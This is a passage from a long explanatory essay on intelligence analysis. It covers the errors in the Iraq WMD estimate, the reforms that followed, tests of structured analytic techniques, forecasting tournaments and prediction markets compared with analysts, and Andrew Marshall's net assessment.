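Both investigations criticized "layering", in which analysts build a new judgment on an old one without carrying over its uncertainty. Analysts based the estimate of up to 500 metric tons of chemical agents largely on gaps in Iraq's accounts of its old stocks and on its capacity to make more. They thought Iraq had added much of this in the past year because photographs from the spring of 2002 seemed to show chemical munitions moving through ammunition depots. That interpretation depended on an earlier judgment that a certain kind of tanker truck was a sign of chemical or biological weapons. The activity was probably routine maintenance and supply. Satellites had also begun photographing suspected sites much more often, and analysts who did not know this may have wrongly concluded that activity had increased.

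Errors also spread from one subject to another. One senior analyst recalled that he and his colleagues had been coming to believe that little remained of Iraq's chemical program. Curveball's reports changed their minds, because they reasoned that a country hiding biological weapons was probably hiding chemical ones too.

The estimators admitted that they lacked specific information on many key aspects of the programs. But their clearest warning about the nuclear program came on page 13, after they had twice stated that Iraq was rebuilding it. There they said they knew even less about its current state than before the Gulf War. The public version, *Iraq's Weapons of Mass Destruction Programs* (2002), was worse because its opening judgments left out the words "we judge" and the admission about missing information.

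The commission thought the analysts' starting hypothesis was reasonable, given Iraq's history, and did not expect them to have discovered the truth, which only a few of Saddam Hussein's closest advisers knew. But better work could have led them to conclude that the tubes were probably for rockets, and to warn readers that the biological weapons case relied on a man no American intelligence officer had been able to question properly.

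### The 2004 law and Directive 203

In December 2004 Congress passed the Intelligence Reform and Terrorism Prevention Act, which created the Director of National Intelligence. The act also required the agencies to have someone responsible for the quality of finished analysis and to set up ways of producing alternative analysis. The commission welcomed this and wanted contrarian groups "licensed to be troublesome". It added that these groups should not just take a harder line, which it considered the flaw of the Team B exercise.

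The requirements led to Directive 203 in 2007. McMahon (2024) explains in *Analytic Tradecraft Standards in an Age of AI* that the directive requires analysis to be objective, timely, independent of politics and based on all available sources. It also sets nine standards for analysts' work, several of which address failures in the Iraq estimate. Analysts have to describe how good their sources are, explain their uncertainty, separate evidence from assumptions and judgments, and say whether a judgment has changed since earlier reports. They also have to argue clearly, make their work relevant to the reader, use visuals where they help, and be accurate.

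The remaining standard is analysis of alternatives, which the directive defines as "the systematic evaluation of differing hypotheses". An analyst who gives one explanation of an event must also consider others and state the assumptions behind them. This standard would have required analysts to set out the full case that the tubes were for rockets, rather than just note that some agencies thought so.

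Analysts can describe a source accurately only if they know its problems. The National Intelligence Council therefore began requiring each agency that collects intelligence to check the reliability of its sources before an estimate uses them.

### The 2007 estimate on Iran

The first prominent test came in December 2007, when the government published the key judgments of a new estimate on Iran's nuclear program. In 2005 the agencies had said with high confidence that Iran was determined to develop nuclear weapons. They now judged with high confidence that Iran had halted its nuclear weapons program in the fall of 2003, and with moderate confidence that it had not restarted the program by mid-2007. They also thought Iran was at least keeping open the option to develop nuclear weapons.

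The document shows the effect of the reforms. The estimators explained what their terms for likelihood and confidence meant and printed the new judgments next to those from 2005 so that readers could see what had changed. They had also considered whether the new intelligence might be Iranian deception.

The dispute was mostly about the first sentence. A footnote defined "nuclear weapons program" as weapon design and any secret work on uranium, which excluded the enrichment that Iran had declared as civilian. But enrichment is usually the hardest part of making a bomb, and Iran was continuing it. Critics such as Henry Kissinger argued that the wording understated the danger, and many news reports did leave the impression that Iran had given up on the bomb. Thomas Fingar, who chaired the National Intelligence Council, replied that the estimators had written for officials who already knew about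 the enrichment and had not expected the text to become public.

Later evidence mostly supports the judgment. International inspectors concluded in 2015 that Iran had run a coordinated weapons effort until the end of 2003 and that some activities had continued until 2009. The estimators had also defined their terms, but they put the definition where few readers would look.

### Analysis of competing hypotheses

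Many agencies tried to meet the new requirements by training analysts in structured analytic techniques, step-by-step procedures meant to expose assumptions and reduce bias. One of the best known is analysis of competing hypotheses. Richards Heuer, a CIA veteran, developed it and explained it in *Analysis of Competing Hypotheses*. He thought analysts usually pick the answer that seems most likely and look for evidence that supports it, without noticing that the same evidence also fits other answers.

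His procedure has eight steps. The analyst lists the possible hypotheses, the evidence and the assumptions, and enters them in a matrix. The analyst rates how consistent each piece of evidence is with every hypothesis before moving on to the next piece. The analyst then removes evidence that does not help distinguish the hypotheses and ranks them by how much evidence counts against each. Finally, the analyst tests how much the ranking depends on a few items, reports on all the hypotheses, and names future events that would change the conclusion.

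The matrix below applies this to the aluminum tubes. The evidence is real, but the ratings are illustrative. They run from −2 (highly inconsistent) to +2 (highly consistent), and only the negative ones count toward the total.

| Evidence | Tubes are for centrifuges | Tubes are for rockets |
|---|---|---|
| The alloy suits both uses | +1 | +1 |
| The dimensions match Iraq's declared rockets exactly | −2 | +2 |
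| The tubes are too narrow and thick for an efficient centrifuge | −1 | 0 |
| The tolerances seem tighter than rockets need | 0 | −1 |
| Iraq says the tubes are for rockets | +1 | +2 |
| **Sum of negative ratings** | **−3** | **−1** |

Rockets are the better explanation because less evidence counts against them. The alloy doesn't help decide between the two, although CIA and DIA analysts thought it pointed to centrifuges. Iraq's statement doesn't help much either, since Iraq would probably have said the same thing if it were lying.

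The result depends heavily on the second row. An analyst who thought Iraq had copied the rocket's dimensions as a disguise might change the −2 to 0, and the hypotheses would then tie at −1. The Army's rocket analysts did not know about the match and believed the walls were too thick for a rocket. If they had left out the second row and added a −2 against rockets, the totals would have been −1 for centrifuges and −3 for rockets, wrongly favoring centrifuges.

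Heuer's second step offers some protection against this by having analysts ask what they would expect to see if each hypothesis were true. For the rocket hypothesis, the obvious check was to compare the tubes with Iraq's rockets and the Italian model, a comparison the CIA had turned down.

### What the tests found

Agencies adopted the technique long before anyone had tested it properly. Mandel, Karvetski and Dhami (2018), in *Boosting intelligence analysts' judgment accuracy*, randomly assigned 50 British intelligence analysts to two groups. One group learned the technique and used it on a problem, while the other worked however it liked and got the training afterward.

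The analysts had to judge which of four tribes a man belonged to. They knew each tribe's share of the population, how common 12 characteristics (such as speaking a certain language) were in each tribe, and which of these characteristics the man had. From this information, the researchers calculated the correct probabilities as 8, 15, 46 and 31 percent, assuming the characteristics were independent of one another.

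| Measure | With the technique | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| Average error, in percentage points | 26 | 21 |
| Average sum of the four probabilities (should be 100%) | 177% | 154% |
| Correlation between rated and actual usefulness of the evidence | 0.68 | 0.17 |

The difference in error was not statistically significant, and with 25 people in each group the experiment could easily have missed a moderate effect in either direction. The technique did not help analysts rank the four tribes either. It did make them much better at recognizing which evidence was useful, but among the analysts who used it, those who were best at this were no more accurate than the others.

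Simple arithmetic did much better. The researchers first adjusted each analyst's four probabilities so that they added up to 100 percent. For example, answers of 20, 30, 40 and 30 percent add up to 120, so each falls by five points. This adjustment reduced the average error across both groups from 23 points to 15. Averaging the adjusted answers of all 50 analysts reduced it to 9 points, a total improvement of 61 percent. Most of the benefit of averaging came from combining the answers of just two or three people.

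Part of this gain came from making the answers less extreme. Someone who ignored the evidence and gave each tribe 25 percent would have had an error of 13.5 points, slightly less than the typical analyst's error after the first adjustment. But the average of all 50 analysts' answers was more accurate than that guess, so the analysts had learned something from the evidence.

The problem was also unlike most intelligence work, because the researchers supplied the hypotheses and exact statistics and told the analysts to assume that the man's answers were truthful. The technique therefore could not help them think of a neglected explanation or suspect a deception, two of its main purposes.

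Dhami, Belton and Mandel reported in 2019 on the written work of 50 analysts, apparently from the same experiment. The trained analysts had not followed all the steps. The evidence was mixed on whether the technique reduced confirmation bias, the tendency to favor evidence for what one already believes, and the technique may have made judgments less consistent. A 2008 experiment by Lehner and colleagues had found that it reduced this bias in people who were not analysts, but not in analysts. By 2024, six experiments had tested the technique. Together they suggested little or no overall benefit and possibly some harm, although parts of the procedure might be useful.

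RAND's 2016 review of structured techniques was somewhat more favorable. It found that American agencies did not systematically evaluate the techniques, and recommended controlled experiments and interviews with analysts and readers. In a pilot comparison of intelligence publications, those that used the techniques generally covered a wider range of outcomes and implications. This helps a policymaker who wants to avoid surprises, but it does not show that the judgments were more accurate. Analysts may also have chosen the techniques for subjects that already called for broader treatment.

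### Objections and the case for transparency

Chang, Berdini, Mandel and Tetlock argued in 2018 that the techniques have two basic problems. First, their designers treat a bias as if it ran in only one direction. A procedure meant to reduce overconfidence can make analysts underconfident, and nobody checks whether it has gone too far. This matters because some analysts are already too cautious. An earlier study of strategic forecasts, which Mandel and colleagues cite, found that the analysts were underconfident and making their probabilities more extreme would have removed much of the error. The Iraq analysts had overcorrected in a similar way after underestimating the nuclear program before 1991.

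Second, splitting a judgment into many small ones may add inconsistency. With four tribes and 12 characteristics, an analyst has to fill in 48 cells, and the instructions do not clearly define "consistent". Two analysts with the same overall view could fill in the cells differently and reach different totals.

Ignoring the positive ratings also discards useful information. According to the State Department's intelligence bureau, Iraq had made unusually little effort to keep the tube purchases secret. An analyst might rate this openness as consistent with both hypotheses and remove it from the analysis. Suppose, using invented numbers, that such openness was 60 percent likely if the tubes were for rockets and 20 percent likely if they were for centrifuges. This evidence should then triple the odds in favor of rockets.

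Defenders reply that accuracy is not the technique's only purpose, and that even a poor matrix is useful if it lets a colleague find the mistake. Heuer recommended the technique for controversial issues in particular, because the matrix leaves an "audit trail" of what the analyst considered. He also wrote that the matrix should not determine the conclusion, and that an analyst who disagrees with the total should look for what the matrix left out and add it.

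The argument is reasonable, but it holds only if someone reads the matrix and the analyst is willing to change it. A CIA matrix on the tubes would have shown the Energy Department's specialists that the row about Iraq's own rockets was missing or had the wrong rating. But Energy had circulated the rockets' dimensions more than a year before the estimate, and the CIA did not change its judgment.

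## How forecasting crowds compared with intelligence analysts

Agencies taught structured techniques for years without knowing whether they made analysts more accurate. Finding out requires recording analysts' predictions and scoring them against what happens. American agencies tried a version of this in the 1950s and gave up. In 2011 the Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity (IARPA), the intelligence community's research agency, began a tournament that instead scored thousands of outside volunteers. The tournament led to a famous claim that amateurs had beaten professional analysts who had access to classified information by 30 percent. The figure comes from a real comparison between two ways of combining forecasts, but it is weak evidence of how good individual amateurs or analysts were.

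### Scoring a set of forecasts

For N forecasts, the Brier score averages the squared gap between the forecast probability f and the outcome o, which is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't:

Brier score = (1/N) × Σ(f − o)²

A perfect forecaster scores 0, and someone who always says 50 percent scores 0.25. Suppose an analyst forecasts 20 events and 8 of them happen.

| Forecast | Number of events | Events that happened | Sum of squared errors |
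|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 10 | 7 | 7 × 0.04 + 3 × 0.64 = 2.20 |
| 10% | 10 | 1 | 1 × 0.81 + 9 × 0.01 = 0.90 |

The errors add up to 3.10, so the analyst's Brier score is 3.10 / 20 = 0.155.

Calibration is the match between stated probabilities and how often the events occur. This analyst is perfectly calibrated at 10 percent and a little overconfident at 80 percent. But good calibration is not enough to make forecasts useful. A colleague who knew that 40 percent of such events happen, and said "40 percent" all 20 times, would be perfectly calibrated without telling anyone which events to expect. The colleague would score 0.24. What the colleague lacks is discrimination, the ability to give higher probabilities to the events that happen than to those that don't. The Brier score combines both qualities:

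Brier score = uncertainty − discrimination + calibration error

Uncertainty is b(1 − b), where b is the share of all the events that happened, so here it is 0.4 × 0.6 = 0.24. Discrimination is the average squared difference between the share of events that happened in each group and the overall share. Both groups differ from the overall share by 0.3, so discrimination is 0.09. Calibration error is the average squared difference between the forecast for each group and the share that happened in it, or (0.01 + 0) / 2 = 0.005. The result is 0.24 − 0.09 + 0.005 = 0.155, as before.

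Because uncertainty depends on the questions rather than on the forecaster, a score means little unless one knows what the questions were.

### Early attempts to grade American estimates

In 1955 the chiefs of the American intelligence agencies ordered reviews of how accurate their past estimates had been. *How Good Is Your Batting Average* (Marchio 2016) describes about 150 of these "validity studies", which the agencies wrote over the next seven years. The reviewers judged most estimates substantially correct, but they gave no percentages, and Marchio found no standard criteria for deciding what counted as correct.

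The reviews were more useful when they explained mistakes. In 1958 Kent's deputy, Abbot Smith, reviewed more than 80 estimates on the Soviet Union. He found hundreds of sound judgments and three serious failures. The estimators had not foreseen how Soviet policy would change after Stalin's death, the upheavals in Eastern Europe in 1956, or the Soviet move into the Middle East in 1955. Smith thought the most important errors were all political and came from the estimators' resistance to the idea that the Soviet bloc would change.

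The reviews apparently stopped in 1962. Kent later wrote that his office was "much relieved". In 1969, Smith argued that a full count was not worth doing. It would cover about 25,000 judgments, many of them conditional or hedged. Sometimes the United States had changed its policy and prevented the predicted event, perhaps because of the estimate. Many judgments were so easy that counting them would be like calculating a major-league team's batting average from games against a sandlot team. In the 1970s, officials tried to keep a running score of political forecasts for one year, but half of the predicted events were never resolved.

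*Assessing estimative accuracy*, an article by Friedman and Zeckhauser, concluded that the American intelligence agencies had never systematically evaluated how accurate their estimates were. By 2016 ODNI had begun to do so for the key judgments in the reports it reviews each year. Michael Morell, a former acting director of the CIA, has said that the agency tracks its judgments and that its results resemble baseball fielding percentages, which are usually well above 90 percent. Outsiders cannot tell how impressive those results are without seeing the questions and the scoring rules.

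### A Canadian unit that kept score

The best public evidence on analysts comes from Canada. Mandel and Barnes (2014), in *Accuracy of forecasts in strategic intelligence*, scored 1,514 forecasts by 15 analysts who covered the Middle East and Africa for the Canadian government between 2005 and 2011. The analysts gave numerical probabilities in internal drafts, but the finished reports expressed them only in words. Two experts from outside the analysts' division judged whether the forecasts had come true.

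The Canadian analysts' Brier score was 0.074. It can be compared with the score in the invented example because the uncertainty in the questions was the same, at 0.240. The analysts' calibration error was a little larger, at 0.016, but their discrimination was twice as good, at 0.182. They put 94 percent of events on the correct side of 50 percent. Their main fault was underconfidence, especially on the subjects that mattered most to policymakers. When they said 75 percent, a figure closer to 90 percent would have been more accurate.

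The score was somewhat better because Mandel and Barnes left out forecasts that were too vague to express as a probability or had ambiguous outcomes. Counting the vague ones as 50 percent worsened the score to 0.097, which is still good.

A more serious doubt is whether the questions were hard. In one sample forecast, the analysts gave a 10 percent chance that either of two countries would decide to start an offensive war within six months, and most people could have made that forecast. In a follow-up study of 3,622 forecasts, *Geopolitical Forecasting Skill in Strategic Intelligence*, Mandel and Barnes found that the key judgments were as accurate as the rest. They took this as evidence that easy topics did not explain the results, but an important judgment can also be easy. Nobody gave the same questions to people outside the unit, so the study shows that these analysts were accurate but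 not whether they were more accurate than other people.

### The ACE tournament

IARPA's tournament allowed that kind of comparison. From 2011 to 2015, its Aggregative Contingent Estimation (ACE) program paid research teams to develop better ways to collect and combine forecasts. Each team recruited its own forecasters and ran its own website, but all had to answer the same questions about events a few weeks to several months ahead, according to *Forecasting forecaster accuracy* (2021). The forecasts that Friedman and colleagues rounded to words came from this tournament.

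The intelligence community chose the questions, on subjects such as oil prices, clashes between China and Japan, and changes of leadership in Russia and Zimbabwe. *Evidence on good forecasting practices from the Good Judgment Project* (Kokotajlo 2019), a review for the research group AI Impacts, reports that the organizers tried to pick questions with a reasonable answer between 10 and 90 percent. One question was whether violence in the South China Sea would kill anyone in 2013. The organizers used Brier's original formula, which adds the squared errors for "yes" and "no", so its scores are twice as high as those above.

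Five teams competed, along with a control group whose forecasts the organizers simply averaged. The Good Judgment Project, led by the psychologists Barbara Mellers and Philip Tetlock, won, beating the control group's score by 60 percent in the first year and 78 percent in the second. According to *Forecasting tournaments* (2014), its best methods were on the correct side of 50 percent in 86.2 percent of all daily forecasts. Its individual forecasters averaged about 75 percent, though not on exactly the same questions.

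### Selection, training and teams

The project recruited thousands of volunteers online. Most were American men, and more than half had postgraduate training. Mellers, Stone and colleagues studied 743 of them over two years and reported in *The psychology of intelligence analysis* (2015) that the more accurate forecasters tended to score higher on cognitive ability, political knowledge and open-mindedness, to spend longer on each question, and to update their forecasts more often.

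Each year the project identified the most accurate 2 percent of its forecasters, called them "superforecasters", and put them on teams together the following year. About 70 percent of them stayed in the top group from one year to the next, whereas almost all would have dropped out if their success had been luck. Superforecasters were more accurate looking 300 days ahead than ordinary forecasters were looking 100 days ahead.

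The project also gave randomly chosen volunteers about an hour of training. They learned to start from how often similar events had happened, to average different estimates, and to watch for common biases. Training improved Brier scores by 6 to 11 percent, depending on the year. Part of the gain may have come from extra effort, because trained forecasters also made more forecasts per question. When forecasters noted which parts of the training they were using, only the comparison with similar past events was associated with better accuracy.

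People who worked in teams and shared their reasoning were 23 percent more accurate on average than people who worked alone. Kokotajlo also quotes Tetlock's comparison of whole groups, in which ordinary teams beat the crowd by about 10 percent, prediction markets beat ordinary teams by about 20 percent, and superforecaster teams beat the markets by 15 to 30 percent. If those gains compound, a superforecaster team's error was roughly 40 to 50 percent below the crowd's. That figure combines the effects of talent, teamwork and motivation, so it does not show the effect of selection alone.

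### Combining the forecasts

The project's official answers came from formulas that combined many people's forecasts. In a simple version, the first step is a weighted average, where p is each person's latest forecast and w is larger for people with better records:

m = Σ(w × p) / Σw

The second step, called extremizing, pushes the average toward 0 or 1:

t = mᵃ / (mᵃ + (1 − m)ᵃ)

If a is 1, the forecast stays the same, and larger values push it closer to 0% or 100%. The reason is that each forecaster knows only part of the relevant evidence and is rightly cautious. If several people with different evidence all lean the same way, their combined evidence justifies more confidence than any of them has.

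Suppose three forecasters say 60, 65 and 77.5 percent, and the third has twice the weight of each of the others because of a better record. The weighted average is 70 percent, or odds of 7 to 3. If a is 2, the formula squares the odds to 49 to 9, which is about 84 percent. This reduces the squared error from 0.09 to about 0.02 if the event happens, but raises it from 0.49 to about 0.71 if it doesn't. Extremizing therefore lowers the average error only if events with an average forecast of 70 percent happen more than about 77 percent of the time.

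The right value of a depends on the forecasters. Mandel and Barnes applied the same formula to the Canadian analysts' forecasts and found that a value of 2.2 worked best. It reduced the typical gap between forecast and frequency from 12.7 percentage points to 4.2. But they chose that value using the same forecasts they tested it on, and they warned other agencies not to copy it without studying their own records. Using 2.2 would make an overconfident group's forecasts less accurate.

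### Where the 30 percent claim came from

On November 1, 2013, the Washington Post columnist David Ignatius wrote that the tournament's top forecasters had done "about 30 percent better" than the average for intelligence analysts who could read intercepts. People usually trace the claim to an unpublished 2015 paper by IARPA's program manager, Seth Goldstein, and colleagues. That paper covers 139 questions from the fall of 2013 to the early summer of 2014, and fewer than a fifth had closed when Ignatius wrote. Urtubey De Césaris and Koehler, who work for Good Judgment, the company that grew out of the project, suggest he may have seen the previous year's results, but they do not know whether he had.

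Goldstein's team compared the project's forecasts with a prediction market for intelligence staff. In such a market, people trade contracts that pay a fixed amount, such as $1, if an event happens, so a price of 60 cents implies a probability of about 60 percent. The Intelligence Community Prediction Market opened on a classified network in 2010 and used points instead of money. Samotin, Friedman and Horowitz (2022), in *Obstacles to Harnessing Analytic Innovations in Foreign Policy Analysis*, report that about 4,300 people made some 190,000 forecasts on it before its funding ran out in 2020.

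The consultancy Arb published the most careful review of the claim, *Comparing top forecasters and domain experts*, in 2022. The table shows what Goldstein's team compared, including the Good Judgment Project's own prediction market.

| | Analysts' market | Project's market | Project's best formula |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forecasters | Intelligence staff | Volunteers | Volunteers, including some superforecasters |
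| Information | Public and classified | Public | Public |
| How forecasts were combined | Market price | Market price | Weighted by past accuracy, expertise and test results, then extremized |
| Brier score | About 0.23 | About the same as the analysts' market | About 0.15 |

0.15 is about 35 percent lower than 0.23. But the comparison did not isolate the superforecasters, although project members later described it as if it had. It also did not include analysts' written reports. The volunteers' advantage largely disappeared when both groups used a market. According to Arb, the simple average of the volunteers' forecasts was notably worse than the analysts' market.

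Much of the gap therefore probably came from the formula. A market needs many active traders for its price to reflect what people know, and a classified market can admit only a limited number of people. Asking everyone for a probability avoids this problem. *Are markets more accurate than polls* (2019) reports that such answers, when combined well, were at least as accurate as market prices. Nobody has published a test of the project's formula on intelligence analysts' forecasts, so it is unclear how much of the gap would remain if their forecasts were combined this way.

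The two groups also had different incentives. The volunteers received gift cards, worth $150 for the year by one account, while the analysts earned points. The analysts chose which questions to answer, and some may have treated the market as a break from their work. In a comment on Arb's review, Christian Ruhl, who has written about government forecasting, noted that an analyst who specialized in the Horn of Africa might have been forecasting the ruble.

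The scoring rule may have favored the volunteers too. The organizers averaged each question's daily scores, so a single day counted for more if the question closed early. When a question such as whether a president will lose office by December closes early, the answer is usually yes. Volunteers could therefore improve their expected scores by stating slightly higher probabilities than they believed. The traders in both markets had no such incentive because they earned points under a different rule. Goldstein's team also picked the best of the project's formulas after seeing the results, but several others came within 2 percent of it, so that choice can explain little of the difference.

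It is still remarkable that traders without access to secret information did about as well in their market as analysts with access did in theirs. This might be because secret information helps little with such questions, because the analysts gave it too much weight, or because they rarely looked for it before trading, but the scores can't show which explanation is right.

### The market and the written reports

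Analysts' main product is the written report. *Comparative evaluation of the forecast accuracy of analysis reports* (Stastny and Lehner, 2018) compared such reports with the same internal market. Stastny and Lehner turned 99 forecasts from 41 highly regarded reports into questions for the market. The reports gave no numerical probabilities, so five experienced analysts read them and judged what probability each report implied.

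The readers' interpretations were off by 0.416 on average, compared with 0.302 for the market. Newer information does not seem to explain the difference, because the market's advantage was smallest on questions posted longest after the report, when its traders had the most additional news. The advantage also remained when readers updated the report's implied forecast for recent events.

Neither source did well in absolute terms. The study's calibration table shows that only 18 of the 99 events happened. The reports seemed to give 24 of the events roughly a 70 percent chance, and 8 of those happened. The table implies Brier scores of about 0.22 for the reports and 0.14 for the market. The market's score was hardly better than the 0.15 that someone would have got by saying 18 percent every time, although nobody could have known that base rate in advance.

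The wording of the questions may partly explain the market's lead. In an example Stastny and Lehner invented, a report warns that a country is at greater risk of widespread violence, and the matching question asks whether fighting will kill at least 100 people within a week. A reader could believe the warning and still not know what probability its author would give to that many deaths in a week. But the market's lead was just as large on 28 vaguer questions that kept closer to the reports' language.

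Mandel (2019), in *Too soon to tell if the US intelligence community prediction market*, objected that the study had measured the five readers more than the reports. The readers' own forecasts, made before they read each report, scored 0.194, almost the same as the market's 0.188. (These scores differ from the ones above because Mandel counted a question once for each reader.) Their interpretations of the reports scored 0.252. Readers whose own forecasts were worse also had worse scores for their interpretations, with a correlation of 0.98 across the five. Because each reader had worked alone, the near tie with the market was hard to credit to the wisdom of crowds.

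Lehner and Stastny (2019), in *A response to Mandel’s (2019) commentary on Stastny and Lehner (2018)*, replied that two forecasts of the same events will inevitably correlate to some degree. Readers' interpretations of the reports correlated at 0.43 with their own forecasts and at 0.26 with other readers' forecasts, so Lehner and Stastny attributed only about 12 percent of the variation to the readers' opinions. They added that a report is only as accurate as its readers' understanding of it.

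With this answer, they defend the study as a test of what reports communicate. On 22 of the 83 questions with more than one reader, the readers' interpretations differed by at least 50 percentage points, so policymakers could easily have come away with opposite impressions. But the study does not show that the analysts who wrote the reports were poor forecasters, or that a market would beat them if they wrote down their own probabilities.

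The agencies made little use of the market. One official estimated analysts had cited it in only 10 to 20 finished reports while it ran. Samotin and colleagues interviewed 25 national security professionals who knew about the forecasting programs. Sixty percent pointed to bureaucratic politics, including the lack of any career reward for using crowd forecasts, and 56 percent said officials had little interest in probabilities. Nearly half thought colleagues did not know how accurate the forecasts were.

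### AI forecasters

AI systems can now answer the same kinds of questions. The Forecasting Research Institute runs ForecastBench, a test that compares language models with people on questions about future events. In October 2025 its researchers reported that superforecasters still led, with a difficulty-adjusted Brier score of 0.081, compared with 0.101 for the best model, OpenAI's GPT-4.5. On a straight-line projection, the models would catch up around November 2026. Much stronger models have appeared since, so the comparison gives only a lower limit on how well AI systems can forecast now.

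### From short questions to long-range ones

Tournament questions close within about a year, while many composite questions concern the next decade. Kokotajlo notes that geopolitical events seem somewhat predictable up to two years ahead and much less so at five or ten. The American validity studies also found that estimates covering two or three years did better than those covering three to ten. A good record on short questions is some evidence of careful thinking, but it does not show that the forecaster can predict events ten years ahead.

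Forecasters can split a long-range question into short-range ones whose answers bear on it, but scores on the short-range questions don't measure how well forecasters relate those answers to the long-range question. Suppose, using invented numbers, that in 1960 two forecasters both saw a 50 percent chance that the Soviets had a crash missile program. The first thought satellites had a 70 percent chance of finding a large launch site within a year if the program existed, and a 20 percent chance if it didn't. The second thought the chance was 45 percent either way. Both would have forecast a 45 percent chance of finding a site and received the same score. If no site turned up, however, the first should have lowered the chance of a crash program to 27 percent, while the second should have kept it at 50 percent. Asking both for their conditional probabilities would have exposed the disagreement,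 but they could have been scored only on the condition that turned out to be true.

Rare disasters are even harder to score. If an event has a 1 percent chance, a forecaster who correctly says 1 percent has an expected Brier score of 0.00990. One who says 0.1 percent, understating the danger tenfold, has an expected score of 0.00998. Telling the two forecasters apart would take a very large number of similar questions. An average also gives every question equal weight, so an agency could score very well over hundreds of them and still miss a war. Smith's three serious failures were of this kind, because the estimators were usually right about the Soviet Union but wrong when it changed.

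Policymakers may also need something other than a forecast. A 1980 review of American estimates, which Marchio quotes, argued that they most want to know which elements of a situation would make their preferred outcome more likely. Stastny and Lehner found a hint that written analysis can help with this. In 37 cases, readers moved their forecasts away from what a report implied, and in 32 of those cases they became more accurate. They had apparently learned from the report's explanation of events while rejecting its prediction.

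## Net assessment as diagnosis rather than prediction

Net assessment is a long-range comparison of two competitors, made to diagnose strengths, weaknesses and trends. Andrew Marshall, an economist who joined RAND in 1949, developed it into a separate kind of analysis in the early 1970s and ran the Pentagon's Office of Net Assessment from 1973 until January 2015. He wanted senior officials to know whether the United States had a problem, how big it was, whether it was getting worse, and what was causing it.

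### What estimates and systems analysis left out

During the missile gap, intelligence officers estimated Soviet forces without comparing them with planned American ones. Marshall thought a country's strength couldn't be judged that way, and wrote in a 1966 paper that military power can be estimated only relative to another country or alliance. *Evaluating Military Balances Through the Lens of Net Assessment* (Skypek, 2010) quotes this paper and several memos in which Marshall defined net assessment. In May 1973 he explained that net assessments, unlike threat assessments, would also cover American forces, programs and policies.

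Marshall had used systems analysis at RAND, but he thought it was incomplete because it reduced complicated problems to quantities. It also usually ranked weapons by an American criterion. In 1982 Marshall wrote that Soviet planners probably assumed different scenarios and objectives and used different measures of effectiveness. An analyst could therefore find the cheapest way to destroy a set of targets without learning whether losing them was what Soviet leaders feared most. Systems analysts did consider the opponent's reactions. Wohlstetter's team, for example, recognized that the Soviets could answer additional bases with more bombs. But systems analysts studied such reactions to choose among American options for one job, while Marshall wanted to follow a competition between two governments over decades.

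His example of what a count of forces can miss was the German victory over France in 1940. The two sides had similar forces and equipment, which might have suggested a stalemate, but the Germans had found better ways to use theirs. Skypek notes, however, that the Allies were outnumbered in the sector where the Germans broke through, so a more detailed count would have revealed some of the danger. He also notes that countries with larger forces have won most of their wars against countries with smaller ones.

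### How the office began

The government had compared the two sides before. From 1953, a committee under the National Security Council regularly reported to President Eisenhower on how a nuclear war with the Soviet Union might go. After the January 1956 report, Eisenhower wrote in his diary that the country would suffer "practically total economic collapse" and that about 65 percent of the population would need medical care, most of whom would have no chance of getting it. Robert McNamara later had the committee abolished because he thought that it duplicated other work and that its last report was an inadequate basis for planning.

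In November 1971 President Nixon, dissatisfied with the CIA's reporting on Soviet forces, created a Net Assessment Group on the National Security Council staff, led by Marshall. The following August, the group proposed comparing the efficiency and effectiveness of the American and Soviet militaries. Defense Secretary Melvin Laird objected, partly because there was no well-understood method for such a study. Marshall also believed that the necessary methods did not exist yet.

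In March 1973 Marshall advised Henry Kissinger, the national security adviser, to start with a small experimental study, perhaps of military manpower. He warned that a committee on how to do net assessment was "not likely to produce much of value", although it might get the departments involved. Three weeks later, in *Program for National Net Assessment* (1973), Kissinger ordered a committee to define the process and its methods, with Marshall as chairman.

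That April, Marshall wrote that net assessors should aim at "diagnosis of problems and opportunities, rather than recommended actions". Admiral Thomas Moorer, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, replied that the concept was still poorly defined and that civilians should not assess military matters. Nixon approved the program in June. Marshall's former RAND colleague James Schlesinger was about to take over the Defense Department, and Marshall moved there that autumn to direct the office.

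### The steps of a net assessment

The assessor first chooses a competition to study. It can be regional, such as the balance between NATO and the Warsaw Pact in Central Europe, or limited to one kind of force, such as navies or nuclear weapons. The assessor then compares both sides' weapons, doctrine, training and logistics. Marshall also wanted to know how each country designed and bought its equipment, because this affects how much a weapon costs and how long it takes to deliver.

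The next step is to study trends. A defense budget that grows by 3 percent a year changes little from one year to the next, but after twenty years it is about 80 percent larger. Trends can also interact. In one of Skypek's examples, a country buys combat aircraft for a decade but can't afford precision weapons for them. Once economic growth lets it buy the weapons, its existing aircraft suddenly become much more dangerous to its neighbor.

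The assessor looks for asymmetries, areas where one side has an advantage. The neighbor may still be stronger on land and at sea, which would affect how each country prepared for a war. The office often used war games to find out how each side might see the balance, with a team for each country and another as referee. It also worked out scenarios for the next 20 to 25 years. The finished assessment describes the important asymmetries, the opportunities they create, the likely effect of allies and other countries, and the questions that need more study. Senior officials then decide what to do.

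The armed services held much of the necessary information and were sometimes reluctant to give a civilian office evidence of their own weaknesses. Some of the Pentagon's data were also imprecise or out of date.

Costs are part of the comparison because a country may be unable to sustain the forces it has. Suppose two rivals each spend $60 billion a year on defense, but one has an annual output of $1,000 billion and the other $500 billion. The first spends 6 percent of its output on defense and the second 12 percent, so the second will probably find it harder to sustain its forces.

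Analysts could not calculate the Soviet burden this easily, because the Soviet government set prices and kept most military spending secret. In 1976 the CIA roughly doubled its estimate, from 6–8 percent of Soviet output to 11–13 percent. The main reason was that Soviet weapons cost more rubles than it had thought, not that there were more of them. The higher estimate could mean that Soviet leaders were willing to sacrifice more for military power, which would suggest a more dangerous opponent. It could also mean that their arms industry was inefficient and the economy was under greater strain, which would suggest a weaker one. In 1989 Mikhail Gorbachev announced a defense budget almost four times as large as the one his government had been publishing, but economists continued to disagree about the real burden.

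### The nuclear balance in the late 1970s

The office's work on the nuclear balance had a clearer effect on policy. In August 1976, while Team B was at work, Marshall wrote a memo about where the balance was heading. American policy still relied on assured destruction, the ability to devastate Soviet society even after a Soviet first strike. The Soviets already had more ICBMs than the United States, but Marshall worried more about two trends that could "erode" this ability.

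The first was the improving accuracy of Soviet missiles, which put American missiles in silos at greater risk and could leave the United States with less to retaliate with. The Soviets were also preparing to survive a war by dispersing industry, storing grain, building underground shelters for their leaders, and making plans to protect civilians. Marshall thought these preparations did not fit the American view that neither side could survive a nuclear war in any meaningful sense. If Soviet leaders judged the balance by how much of their state would survive, the damage the Americans could do to Soviet cities was not a sufficient measure of deterrence.

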